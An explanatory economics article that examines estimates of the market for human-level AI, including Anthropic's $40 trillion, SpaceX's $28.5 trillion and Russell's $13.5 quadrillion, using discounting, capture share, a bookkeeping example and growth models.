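# The economic size of markets for human-level AI, and what it implies for investment

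## What "the size of a market" means for human-level AI

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, by itself or through robots. Nobody sells it yet, but companies and researchers have made very different estimates of what it would be worth. An estimate for a single product may be tens of billions of dollars a year. Amazon's 1997 prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public), for example, described a $90 billion world book market, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested in its own prospectus in 2026 that its opportunity was the $40 trillion a year of work that knowledge workers do, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. For AI that can do everything, *If We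 Succeed* (Russell, 2022) estimates $13.5 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion).

Most of that gap comes from measuring different things and has little to do with disagreement about AI. Amazon's figure was a year's sales of an existing product. Anthropic's is the value of a year of human work. Russell's is the value today of all the extra income the world would ever receive.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ, and the definition affects the size of the market. Russell means systems that quickly learn to perform well at any task where humans perform well. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick uses a narrower test, which is whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. An AI that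 passed only Mollick's test could compete for much of the world's office work but very little of its construction or nursing work.

At the end of 2026, the best models carry out long stretches of computer work alone. In testing, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But on everyday tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, the two leading models met 65% of what the institute asks of its employees, and all of their work had to be revised or rejected (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The next generation also fell short of the employee standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). On paid freelance projects, Fable 5 matched or beat the human professional 15.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the best AI agent when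 the test began (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

### Revenue, wages and value

Revenue is the money a seller takes in over a period. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

The total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every possible customer. It is an upper limit, not a forecast, and companies have wide freedom in how they estimate it. SpaceX, which also has an AI business, claimed a TAM of $28.5 trillion in its 2026 prospectus, including $26.5 trillion from AI. Ryan Cummings, a Stanford economist, told Axios the number was "farcical". The US securities regulator is supposed to question exaggerated claims, but Dorothy Lund, who teaches securities law at Columbia, thought it very unlikely to do so in SpaceX's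 case.

A wage bill is the total paid to workers for a kind of work in a year. Investors often treat it as the total addressable market (TAM) of any AI that could do the same work. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC argues in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) that if Claude replaces the work of writing code from end to end, its TAM is "essentially the labor market for that work output". This holds only if the AI's seller can charge about what the workers earned. Brunicki doubts that Anthropic could easily keep a large share, because companies may turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems.

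Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Wages and profits are both paid out of it. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added of every producer in a country, with some adjustment for taxes. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Axios described SpaceX's TAM as "a quarter of world GDP", but this is a guide to scale and not a true share, because revenue includes the supplies that firms buy from one another and GDP does not. Economists also use GDP per person as an approximate measure of living standards, as Wynne and Derr do for the period since 1870 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*.

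Social value is everything a product is worth to the people it benefits, whether or not they pay for it. Consumer surplus is the part of this value that buyers keep when they pay less than the product is worth to them. The capture share is the fraction of the value created that the seller keeps, and much of the argument about AI investment depends on it. Abundanist's *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a commentator's essay, describes a common belief among heads of AI companies and their investors that the first company to reach AGI will collect roughly the whole white-collar wage bill, about $9 trillion a year in the United States. This belief, which the essay calls a misperception, implies a capture share close to one.

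Wages don't capture the value of preventing deaths, so health needs a separate measure. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. This figure measures social value, and a seller could not necessarily charge that much for saving a particular patient.

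### Yearly flows and one-off sums

Revenue, total addressable market (TAM), wage bills and GDP are flows, measured in dollars per year, while the price of a company is a single sum. Headlines often mix the two. One in Fortune put a $30 trillion market at nearly 40% of the value of the entire US stock market. The $30 trillion is one year of wages, whereas the stock market's value is today's price for all the profits that listed companies may ever earn.

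Turning a flow into a sum takes a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future income is marked down to get its value today. At 5%, $105 due in a year is worth $100 now, and $100 due in twenty years is worth about $38. Net present value is what a whole stream of future income comes to after this marking down. For an income Y that arrives every year for ever, at a discount rate r, the sum is

Y/(1 + r) + Y/(1 + r)² + Y/(1 + r)³ + … = Y/r

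or, in words, value = yearly income / discount rate. An income of $100 a year at 5% is worth $2,000. The logic is easy to check from the other end: a person with $2,000 in an account that pays 5% can draw $100 every year and never touch the $2,000. The same division turns an extra $674 trillion of world income a year into Russell's $13.5 quadrillion.

The value depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% the same $100 a year is worth $3,333, and at 10% only $1,000. If the income grows by a rate g each year, the divisor shrinks to r − g, so 2% growth with a 5% discount rate also gives $3,333. As g approaches r, the value grows without limit, which is a problem when valuing a technology that might speed up growth itself. The formula also applies only to income that never stops. If rivals catch up and the $100 a year ends after five years, it is worth $433 at 5%, about a fifth of the value of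 the permanent stream.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much profit a company must make to justify its price. Mint reported that people familiar with Anthropic's planned share sale expected it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At a 10% discount rate and with no growth, a price of $2 trillion requires a profit of $200 billion a year forever. That is far more than Anthropic's total revenue in 2026, and half a percent of $40 trillion.

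Some published numbers are running totals rather than yearly flows or present values. The research firm IDC, which Anthropic cited in its prospectus, estimates that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. If the count starts in 2026, that averages less than $4 trillion a year, which is the figure to compare with yearly world GDP of $118 trillion.

### An example: bookkeeping

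In a hypothetical region, 1,000 bookkeepers each earn $50,000 a year keeping the accounts of 10,000 small businesses, so the wage bill is $50 million. The bookkeeping firms charge each client $6,000 a year, for total revenue of $60 million. They spend $6 million of it on software, rent and other supplies, so their value added is $54 million, of which $50 million goes to wages and $4 million to the owners. The average client would pay up to $9,000 for the service, so it is worth $90 million to the clients, and their consumer surplus is $30 million.

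Now a company offers an AI service that keeps the books equally well for $600 a year, and every client switches. The company spends $400 of that per client on compute (the computing power that runs the model), customer support and correcting mistakes.

| Per year | Human bookkeepers | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Price per client | $6,000 | $600 |
| Seller's revenue | $60 million | $6 million |
| Cost of providing the service | $56 million | $4 million |
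| Seller's profit | $4 million | $2 million |
| Value to clients | $90 million | $90 million |
| Consumer surplus | $30 million | $84 million |

An analyst who had used the wage bill as the total addressable market (TAM) would have told investors that the market was worth $50 million, but the seller won every customer and took in only $6 million. Sales of bookkeeping fell by about nine-tenths, even though every business still had its books in order, and nearly all the gain went to the clients.

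The region used to put $56 million a year of labour and supplies into bookkeeping and now puts in $4 million, so the AI creates $52 million a year of value by freeing those resources for other uses. The seller's capture share is about 4%, its $2 million divided by that $52 million. The calculation assumes that the bookkeepers find other work worth as much as their old work. If none of them ever worked again, $50 million of what the clients gained would be the bookkeepers' lost pay, and the region would be only $2 million a year better off.

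At a 5% discount rate, the seller's profit is worth $40 million as a permanent stream, and an investor who paid more than that for the company would lose money. By the same calculation, the wage bill is worth $1 billion and the value to clients $1.8 billion. Two people could therefore both do the arithmetic correctly and put the size of this market at $1.8 billion and at $2 million, the seller's profit for one year, which is a ratio of 900 to 1.

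The example leaves out businesses that never had a bookkeeper but would buy the service at $600. How many there are depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. The example also assumes the AI can do the whole job. In practice, one task that still needs a person, such as chasing a missing receipt, can be a weak link that limits how much work gets done, however cheap the rest becomes.

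### How analysts build the estimates

Top-down estimates start from a large total in the national statistics, usually GDP or wages, and take the part that AI might do or add. Anthropic's $40 trillion and Russell's calculation are both top-down estimates. The advantage of this method is that the totals already exist and cover the whole economy. Its weakness is that it values the work at what the work costs or earns when people do it, though AI might do it for much less. In the bookkeeping example, a top-down estimate gives $50 million, more than eight times what the seller earned.

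Bottom-up estimates multiply the number of potential customers by what each would pay, as the data company Snowflake did, according to Hindustan Times. This is usually more careful than a top-down estimate when the product has a known price, but the result depends on who counts as a potential customer. Airbnb and Uber counted all spending on the activity around their product. Uber reached $5.7 trillion in 2019, which a Reuters columnist noted was equivalent to essentially every journey in 175 countries, including public transport. The method can also give a figure that is far too low, as Amazon's $90 billion did by covering only the book market, when Amazon went on to sell much more than books. Estimates for human-level AI are prone to both errors, because it has no established prices yet and many of its uses may be things that nobody buys today.

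The remaining approach estimates what people would pay for an outcome, such as a year of health, instead of measuring an existing market. Suppose a treatment gives a million people one more healthy year each, and each of them values that year at $100,000. The social value is $100 billion. If the maker charges $10,000 a patient, its revenue is $10 billion. Willingness to pay is often the only way to value something that no worker now supplies, such as a cure for a disease that doctors cannot cure, because there is no wage bill to measure. But the estimate is biased because what people will pay depends on how much money they have, so the same year of health counts for less in a poor country than in a rich one. The estimate also stays the same whether the treatment is sold under patent for $10,000 or by a dozen competitors for $50, although the maker's revenue would be much lower in the second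 case.

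## The value of AI that could do any human work

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches $13.5 quadrillion by valuing the goal of giving everyone on Earth, sustainably, a standard of living that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He sets this "somewhat arbitrarily" at the 88th percentile in the United States, the level that 88% of Americans fall below. If everyone lived that well, world GDP would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, or from roughly $9,500 to $94,000 per person for a population of about eight billion.

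The extra income is $674 trillion a year. As a permanent stream at a 5% discount rate it is worth, in trillions of dollars,

(750 − 76) / 0.05 = 13,480

or about $13.5 quadrillion. This assumes that the whole rise happens at once. Russell also gives lower values for a slower arrival: $9.4 quadrillion if the technology comes in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion over twenty.

He does not specify the path in between, but steady growth gives figures close to his. If world GDP grows by 26% a year for ten years and then stays at $750 trillion, the permanent gain starts ten years later, which cuts its present value to $8.3 quadrillion. The smaller gains along the way add $1.7 quadrillion, for a total of $10.0 quadrillion. If the same rise takes twenty years, at 12% a year, the permanent gain is worth $5.1 quadrillion and the gains along the way $2.3 quadrillion.

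A 5% discount rate is low for something as uncertain as human-level AI. Doubling it to 10% halves the present value of a gain that starts immediately and cuts the value of one that starts later by more than half.

| Value today of the extra income | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rise happens at once | $13.5 quadrillion | $6.7 quadrillion |
| Steady growth over ten years | $10.0 quadrillion | $3.8 quadrillion |
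| Steady growth over twenty years | $7.4 quadrillion | $2.2 quadrillion |

Russell has used the figure since at least 2020, when it appeared in his lecture slides. In 2023 he rounded it up to about $14 quadrillion in evidence to the US Senate. In a conference talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) put the "minimum cash value" of AGI at around $15 quadrillion and thought the true value was probably far higher. The figure is a minimum because it counts only the value of spreading a standard of living that many Americans already have, and leaves out better health care, individual teaching and faster science. The term "cash value" is misleading, though, because nobody could collect the money.

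### Why Russell thinks existing technology is enough

World GDP per person rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, and that took factories, railways, electricity, aircraft, computers and many other inventions. Russell argues that a second tenfold rise would need no new invention except the AI itself. Most of the cost of building a bridge or running a school, he says, comes from organising skilled people, who are scarce and slow to train. A general-purpose AI would have all of their skills, so a project would no longer need layers of specialists, contractors and subcontractors. Robots would differ only in their bodies, with legs for construction, wheels for moving goods and rotors for inspecting things from the air.

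Russell's 2020 slides illustrate this with a trip to Australia. In 1800 the trip took ten years, cost the equivalent of a billion dollars and would probably kill the traveller. Now it takes a day and costs about $1,000, because other people have organised everything. Russell proposes the same cost reduction for houses, hospitals, roads and the training of surgeons.

The weak point in Russell's argument is that poor countries already have access to most of this technology, and many are still poor. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), Ian Goldin of Oxford notes that sub-Saharan Africa is 3.4% poorer than it was a decade ago. AI could fill the gap if the region mainly lacks skilled people, but it would help much less if the main shortage is of capital, reliable electricity or working courts. Russell partly concedes this, since he qualifies his description of what everyone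 could have with "politics and economics aside".

### What the calculation leaves out

Russell counts output rather than profit, and AI companies would receive only part of the $674 trillion. In the bookkeeping example, the seller kept about 4% of the value it created.

Russell also leaves out the cost of the machines. A rough estimate can use the numbers that the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti chose for their model of the US economy, in which the capital stock (buildings, machines and equipment) starts at 2.5 times a year's output and 5% of it wears out each year. On those numbers, an extra $674 trillion of output needs about $1.7 quadrillion of extra capital. Replacing what wears out would cost $84 trillion a year, equivalent to another $1.7 quadrillion upfront at a 5% discount rate. The two costs together are a quarter of his total. The true share could well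 be higher, because an economy in which robots do the work would need more machines for each dollar of output than one that still has workers.

Some things can't be scaled up at all. Even if everyone's income rose tenfold, for example, not everyone could have a house by the sea. Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told senators that AI could make better use of land and materials but could not create more of them. He expected competition for both to increase as societies grew richer.

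The calculation depends most heavily on the technology reaching "everyone on Earth". Russell acknowledges that companies, elites or countries might hoard it. But poor countries could miss out even if nobody hoarded anything. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) assumes that very powerful AI arrives and asks what happens to poor countries. Since the Second World War, countries have mostly escaped poverty by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Proenca expects this to stop working, because cheap labour is no advantage against robots. He also expects capital to flow towards rich countries, and the first wave of AI, which does office work, to give poor countries a relatively small boost. He proposes that poor countries build up their own stock of AI-driven machines, but they lack the money to do so.

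Finally, Russell's comparison assumes that world GDP would not grow without human-level AI. If it would have grown by 3% a year anyway, it would reach $750 trillion after 77 years, and the value of AI would be only the extra output before then. At a 5% discount rate, that extra output is worth $11.6 quadrillion. The reduction from Russell's estimate is fairly small because discounting at 5% gives very little weight to output so far in the future.

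### Valuing a tenfold change

A more basic problem is that Russell values every extra dollar equally. This is reasonable for small changes. The price of a coat shows what one more coat is worth to its buyer, so it is a good guide to the value of a few more coats. But it overstates the value of giving everybody ten times as many, because the tenth coat is worth much less to its owner than the first.

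Computers show how much valuing a technology at its old price can overstate its worth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but has not made anyone 100 million times more productive. If the 1970s machine cost $1,000, the modern one would be worth $100 billion at the old price per transistor.

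Estimates based on today's prices can also be too low, because much of the benefit of growth comes from goods that did not exist before, such as a cure that nobody sells yet. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians construct it from prices, and prices change as new goods appear. A tenfold rise in measured GDP could therefore affect people's lives very differently depending on whether it came from more of the existing goods or from new ones.

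Economists usually deal with the first error, the falling value of extra income, through the discount rate. The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, splits the rate into parts:

discount rate = impatience + (aversion to inequality over time × growth rate)

Impatience is the rate at which people mark down future wellbeing only because it is in the future. Aversion to inequality over time measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it equals 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much wellbeing from an extra dollar. With impatience of 3%, aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 3% + 1 × 2% = 5%.

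At the 26% growth rate of the ten-year path above, the same formula gives a discount rate of 29%. The correct discount rate therefore depends on the growth being valued, and a flat 5% cannot be right both for a world with no growth and for one that becomes ten times richer in a decade.

It is simpler to value the wellbeing directly. An aversion of 1 corresponds to what economists call logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The first extra dollar above $76 trillion then counts in full, and the last one before $750 trillion counts for about ten cents. Adding them all up gives

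76 × ln(750/76) = 76 × ln(9.87) ≈ 174

so the extra $674 trillion a year is worth as much as $174 trillion would be at today's value of a dollar. In Russell's comparison the world without AI does not grow, so under the Ramsey rule his 5% is all impatience. Dividing 174 by 0.05 gives about $3.5 quadrillion, roughly a quarter of his figure.

The result is sensitive to both choices. If the 5% already includes an allowance for 2% growth, the rate for impatience alone is 3% and the value is $5.8 quadrillion. At a 10% rate, it is $1.7 quadrillion. Someone who thinks the wellbeing of future people matters almost as much as our own might choose 1%, which gives $17.4 quadrillion, more than Russell's number. At that rate, though, most of the value lies in the distant future, when the world might have become rich anyway. Allowing for 3% growth without AI reduces the value to about $5 quadrillion.

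A stronger aversion to inequality lowers the value further. With an aversion of 2, which many economists would consider reasonable, and 5% impatience, the gain is worth $1.4 quadrillion, and further growth could never raise it above $1.5 quadrillion.

All these versions treat the world as one person with an average income. Actual incomes are very unequal, and a dollar does far more for someone who lives on $1,000 a year than for someone who lives on $50,000. The gain in wellbeing would therefore be larger than the averages suggest if AI lifted everyone to the same level, and much smaller if it mainly made rich countries richer.

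### Comparison with the money invested in AI

One reply is that the exact number hardly matters, because even a hundredth of Russell's figure, $135 trillion, is far more than the $2.4 trillion Goldin gives as the cost of the current AI build-out. Russell told the Senate that investments in AI were "just a rounding error" compared with the potential payoff, which he likened to a magnet pulling the field forward. A year later he said that a trillion dollars for a data centre "sounds like a lot of money, but it's not".

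The reply would work if $2.4 trillion were the full price of human-level AI that made everyone on Earth as well off as Russell describes. Society would then gain enormously under every set of assumptions above. But the spending at most makes human-level AI more likely or brings it sooner, and its value depends on how much it changes the odds or the timing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the $2.4 trillion raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Nobody knows the real figure. With logarithmic utility and 5% impatience, that increase is worth $35 trillion to society, still far more than the cost. If the investors then capture 4% of the value, as the bookkeeping company did, they get $1.4 trillion and lose money, so a project can be a bad investment even when it is an excellent use of the world's resources.

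The comparison also omits the risk of disaster. Russell warned in the same testimony that building such systems could lead to human extinction, because nobody yet knows how to control them. A small increase in that risk could outweigh a large expected gain in income.

### How fast growth models expect output to rise

Russell's figure depends on when the tenfold rise comes, which forecasts of economic growth can help estimate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, calculate that becoming ten times richer in fifteen years takes growth of 16.6% a year, while doubling takes 4.7%. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

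Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects far less. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or about 0.07 points according to *AI's phony war?*, a newsletter essay. That would leave the economy 0.7% larger after ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, which compounds to about 7%. Both results are forecasts of AI's effect within a decade, not estimates of the value of AI that could do all work, so neither contradicts Russell.

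A survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues did ask about rapid progress in AI by 2030. As Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports, economists, professional-level forecasters and the public all expected growth of no more than 4% a year even in that case, and only AI industry insiders went higher. Anthropic's economists have gone higher too. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, which Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes, AI does nearly all knowledge work, improves itself repeatedly and spreads quickly through businesses. US growth then reaches 15% a year, and GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the mildest scenario it is 1.6% higher. At the top of the range, Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain conditions are met, according to Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*

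*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to explain such differences. In its model, production consists of many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Machines improve faster than people do, so they gradually take over more tasks. This increases output and research, and the research improves the machines further. The tasks that people still do are weak links that hold growth back. By the model's formula, even if infinitely productive machines did 95% of the tasks, output would rise only by a factor of about 3.6. Such machines would have to do about 99.5% of the tasks to produce Russell's tenfold rise.

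Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures for the United States. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend, and a tenfold rise does not come before about 2100. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In May 2026, Jones showed slightly faster versions of both cases. Incomes are 15% above trend in 2060 in the slow case, and more than three times the trend by 2040 in the fast case. In both versions of the fast case, the tenfold rise comes in the 2040s.

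An infinite income is impossible, but the mechanism behind it is simple. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, as in the model. If the capital is worth 2.5 years of output, investment adds 8% to it and the stock grows by 3% a year. As long as production needs workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there aren't enough people to work with them. Once machines can do every task, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and output grows at least as fast as the stock of machines. If the machines then become twice as productive, investment adds 16% to the stock instead of 8%, and the stock grows by 11% a year. At four times the productivity, it grows by 27%. When machines also do the research that makes them more productive, nothing in the model stops this from continuing. In reality, land, energy and materials would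 stop it at some point.

Critics disagree about whether Jones and Tonetti's model predicts growth that is too slow or the explosive models predict growth that is too fast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. In it, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks together, so companies can't direct research at the bottleneck tasks, although they would have strong reason to. Companies also can't add digital workers by buying more computing power, and AI has no separate way to improve itself. Coey offers no alternative model, so it is hard to say how much adding these features would speed up growth.

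Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth. But the model has to assume that automation is fast and covers the whole economy, that people keep spending on the things machines make, that there are buyers for the output and firms willing to invest, that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value, and that AI takes over research. They expect at least some of these assumptions to fail. For example, people who become richer may spend more of their money on care, personal services and land, which would shrink the automated part of the economy as a share of the total, however productive it becomes. Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

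## Office and professional services

Russell's calculation covers everything the world could produce, while companies that sell AI today start from the work people already do in offices. Software companies traditionally sized their market by multiplying the number of potential customers by the price of a licence. Forecasters expect total sales of business software to reach $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In 2026 SpaceX put its market for business applications at $22.7 trillion, and Anthropic put the value of office work at more than $40 trillion a year.

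### From the software budget to the payroll

Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 a year and uses a program that saves a tenth of her time. The program is worth at most $8,000 a year to her employer, who still has to pay her, and competition usually pushes the price far below that. A program that did her whole job would be worth up to $80,000.

Sellers of AI argue that their products are moving from the first case to the second. According to Xataka's *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones*, Microsoft could charge for only a fraction of what an Excel user produced, whereas Anthropic's market is everything the user produces. The start-up Mechanize made the same argument for every job when it launched in 2025 with the aim of automating the entire economy. It treated all workers' wages as its potential market, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about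 $60 trillion worldwide.

SpaceX says in its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), that the true value of AGI lies in making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence". It is working with the carmaker Tesla on a product called Macrohard, which it hopes will run entire business processes. SpaceX also offers some business customers outcome-based pricing, in which they pay for a result rather than for access to a program. This kind of pricing would let a seller base its price on the wages a customer would otherwise pay.

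Some evidence suggests that AI can finish large jobs. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A human team would have needed far longer.

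Sellers can also reply to anyone who finds the totals absurd that they need only a sliver. One percent of $40 trillion is $400 billion a year. Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. But a sliver of the money can require a large share of the work, because

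seller's revenue / wage bill = share of the work done × (price of AI / cost of a person)

If AI costs customers a tenth as much as a person for the same work, a seller's AI has to do 10% of the work to bring in revenue equal to 1% of the current wage bill. If it costs a hundredth as much, it has to do all of the work to bring in the same revenue.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

SpaceX's AI business consists of data centres, the Grok models and the social network X. The company estimates its AI market at $26.5 trillion, which it says excludes China and Russia, and divides this into four parts. The right-hand column shows how Cape Fear Advisors, an investment newsletter, thinks SpaceX arrived at each figure.

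| Part of the market | SpaceX's figure | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | $22.7 trillion | An estimate of the whole digital economy |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | A year's rent on the world's AI chips |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | About $12 a month from everyone over the age of ten |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | All digital advertising in 2025 |

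The $22.7 trillion matches a number from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded by Saudi Arabia and five other countries. That number covers all economic activity that relies on digital technology or is significantly enhanced by it. It includes online shopping, card payments, telecoms, streaming and digital banking, and comes to about a fifth of world GDP. Cape Fear Advisors found the organization's report in SpaceX's list of sources, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

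If that is where the figure comes from, it is a poor measure of anything SpaceX could sell. The digital economy includes the price of shoes bought online, for example, which no AI company could collect. The figure measures neither software spending nor office workers' wages, so the argument about payrolls doesn't justify it. The total also seems to cover the whole world, although SpaceX says its figure excludes China and Russia. And the total already includes online advertising, data centres and telecoms, which SpaceX counts again as separate markets.

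The infrastructure figure is more reasonable. SpaceX says that it started from outside forecasts of demand for data centres and added its own assumptions about power, usage and prices, but it doesn't give the full calculation. Cape Fear's reconstruction begins with 235 gigawatts of data-centre demand in 2030, a forecast it attributes to the research organization RAND, and assumes that 70% of it is for AI. Each chip, with its cooling, draws about 1.3 kilowatts and earns rent for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, at the 2025 median price of $3.33 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip:

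235 gigawatts × 70% = 164.5 gigawatts

164.5 gigawatts / 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 126.5 million chips

126.5 million chips × 7,008 hours × $3.33 ≈ $2.95 trillion a year

This is 23% more than SpaceX's figure. A price of $2.71 an hour would give exactly $2.4 trillion.

The result depends on rental prices staying at their current level. Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in early 2023, and the price has since fallen by more than half. Cape Fear projects a price of $1.75 by 2030, at which the same chips would earn $1.55 trillion. Cutting SpaceX's own figure of $2.4 trillion by the same percentage would leave $1.26 trillion.

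SpaceX has one large contract that supports today's price. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for part of the capacity of two data centres that together provide about one gigawatt. That is at least $15 billion per gigawatt a year, and 164.5 gigawatts at that rate would bring in about $2.5 trillion a year. But Anthropic agreed to this price during a shortage. SpaceX says demand for computing in the United States exceeds the available power. Rents could be much lower once the world has built 164.5 gigawatts. Either company can also end the deal at 90 days' notice after the first three months.

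Adding the market for AI infrastructure to the market for applications counts some spending twice. When a law firm pays for an AI service, the AI company passes part of the money on to whoever owns the chips, so that part is included in both markets. A company like SpaceX, which runs its own models on its own chips, would receive only the law firm's payment.

Cape Fear's other reconstructions are a reason for some caution. It rebuilt SpaceX's $870 billion market for satellite broadband from 1.75 billion households paying $42 a month. The amended prospectus instead uses 1.8 billion households paying $31 a month, plus $200 billion of sales to businesses. Cape Fear's total was roughly right but its assumptions were wrong, and the same may be true of its reconstruction for the chips.

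Even so, the $26.5 trillion total for SpaceX's AI market is clearly far too high as a measure of AI sales. Counting ordinary business software instead of the digital economy reduces it to about $5 trillion, and using the lower chip rents brings it below $4 trillion. That still assumes nearly everyone over ten pays for a subscription. In 2025, SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

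SpaceX cautions investors not to give its market estimates "undue weight". Companies rarely get into trouble over such estimates, but in 2024 the US securities regulator settled a case with a small biotech firm it had accused of misleading investors about its market potential and sales prospects, according to Axios.

### Anthropic's $40 trillion

Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), puts the "economic value" of the work that knowledge workers performed in 2025 at more than $40 trillion. Anthropic describes its near-term opportunity as making those workers more productive and so expanding that value. It doesn't say it expects to collect the $40 trillion, and it never calls the number a total addressable market (TAM). The other markets it mentions are much smaller, at $302 billion for cybersecurity and $2 trillion for spending by drug companies.

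The number is hard to check. Anthropic introduces it with "we believe", and the Hindustan Times article on how the company arrived at it gives no calculation. In August, reports of Anthropic's plans had put the market at more than $30 trillion.

The earlier figure of $40 trillion is 34% of the world's $118 trillion GDP, which is high but possible for all the work done by lawyers, programmers, managers, analysts and others who mainly handle information. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the figure absurd because the US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year, but this objection is weak because Anthropic sells worldwide.

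The $40 trillion figure is much less plausible as a sum of salaries, which is how Xataka reads it. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If knowledge workers earned $40 trillion of that, only a fifth would be left for everyone who farms, builds, drives, cooks, cleans or works in a factory. With Mechanize's higher total of $60 trillion, a third would be left.

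US wages provide another check. American white-collar workers earn about $9 trillion a year, or 28% of US GDP. If the share were the same worldwide, white-collar wages would total about $33 trillion. The true figure must be lower, because poorer countries have proportionally fewer office jobs.

Anthropic may instead mean value added, which includes profits as well as wages. World wages of $50 trillion are 42% of world GDP, and at the same share, wages would make up about $17 trillion of the $40 trillion. Wages are probably a larger share of value added in office work than in mining or property, so a fair guess for the wage bill is between $17 trillion and $33 trillion. That range is the starting point for an AI company that hopes to compete for payrolls. If the company only makes workers more productive, as Anthropic describes, a 10% improvement would be worth up to $4 trillion a year, shared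 among the workers, their employers, their customers and the AI company.

### What Anthropic sells now

Anthropic's revenue was $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers produce about $10 trillion of value a quarter, so its revenue was 0.17% of that. If its AI costs a tenth as much as a person, the AI did at most about 1.7% of the work. The real share is probably smaller, since people also use Claude for things they would never have paid a person to do.

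Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly. It was $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025, and grew about 45% in the third quarter over the quarter before, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Most of that quarterly growth may have come by the end of July, when revenue was already running at more than $65 billion a year. Revenue for the third quarter as a whole is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so if Anthropic measures both figures the same way, August and September can have added little.

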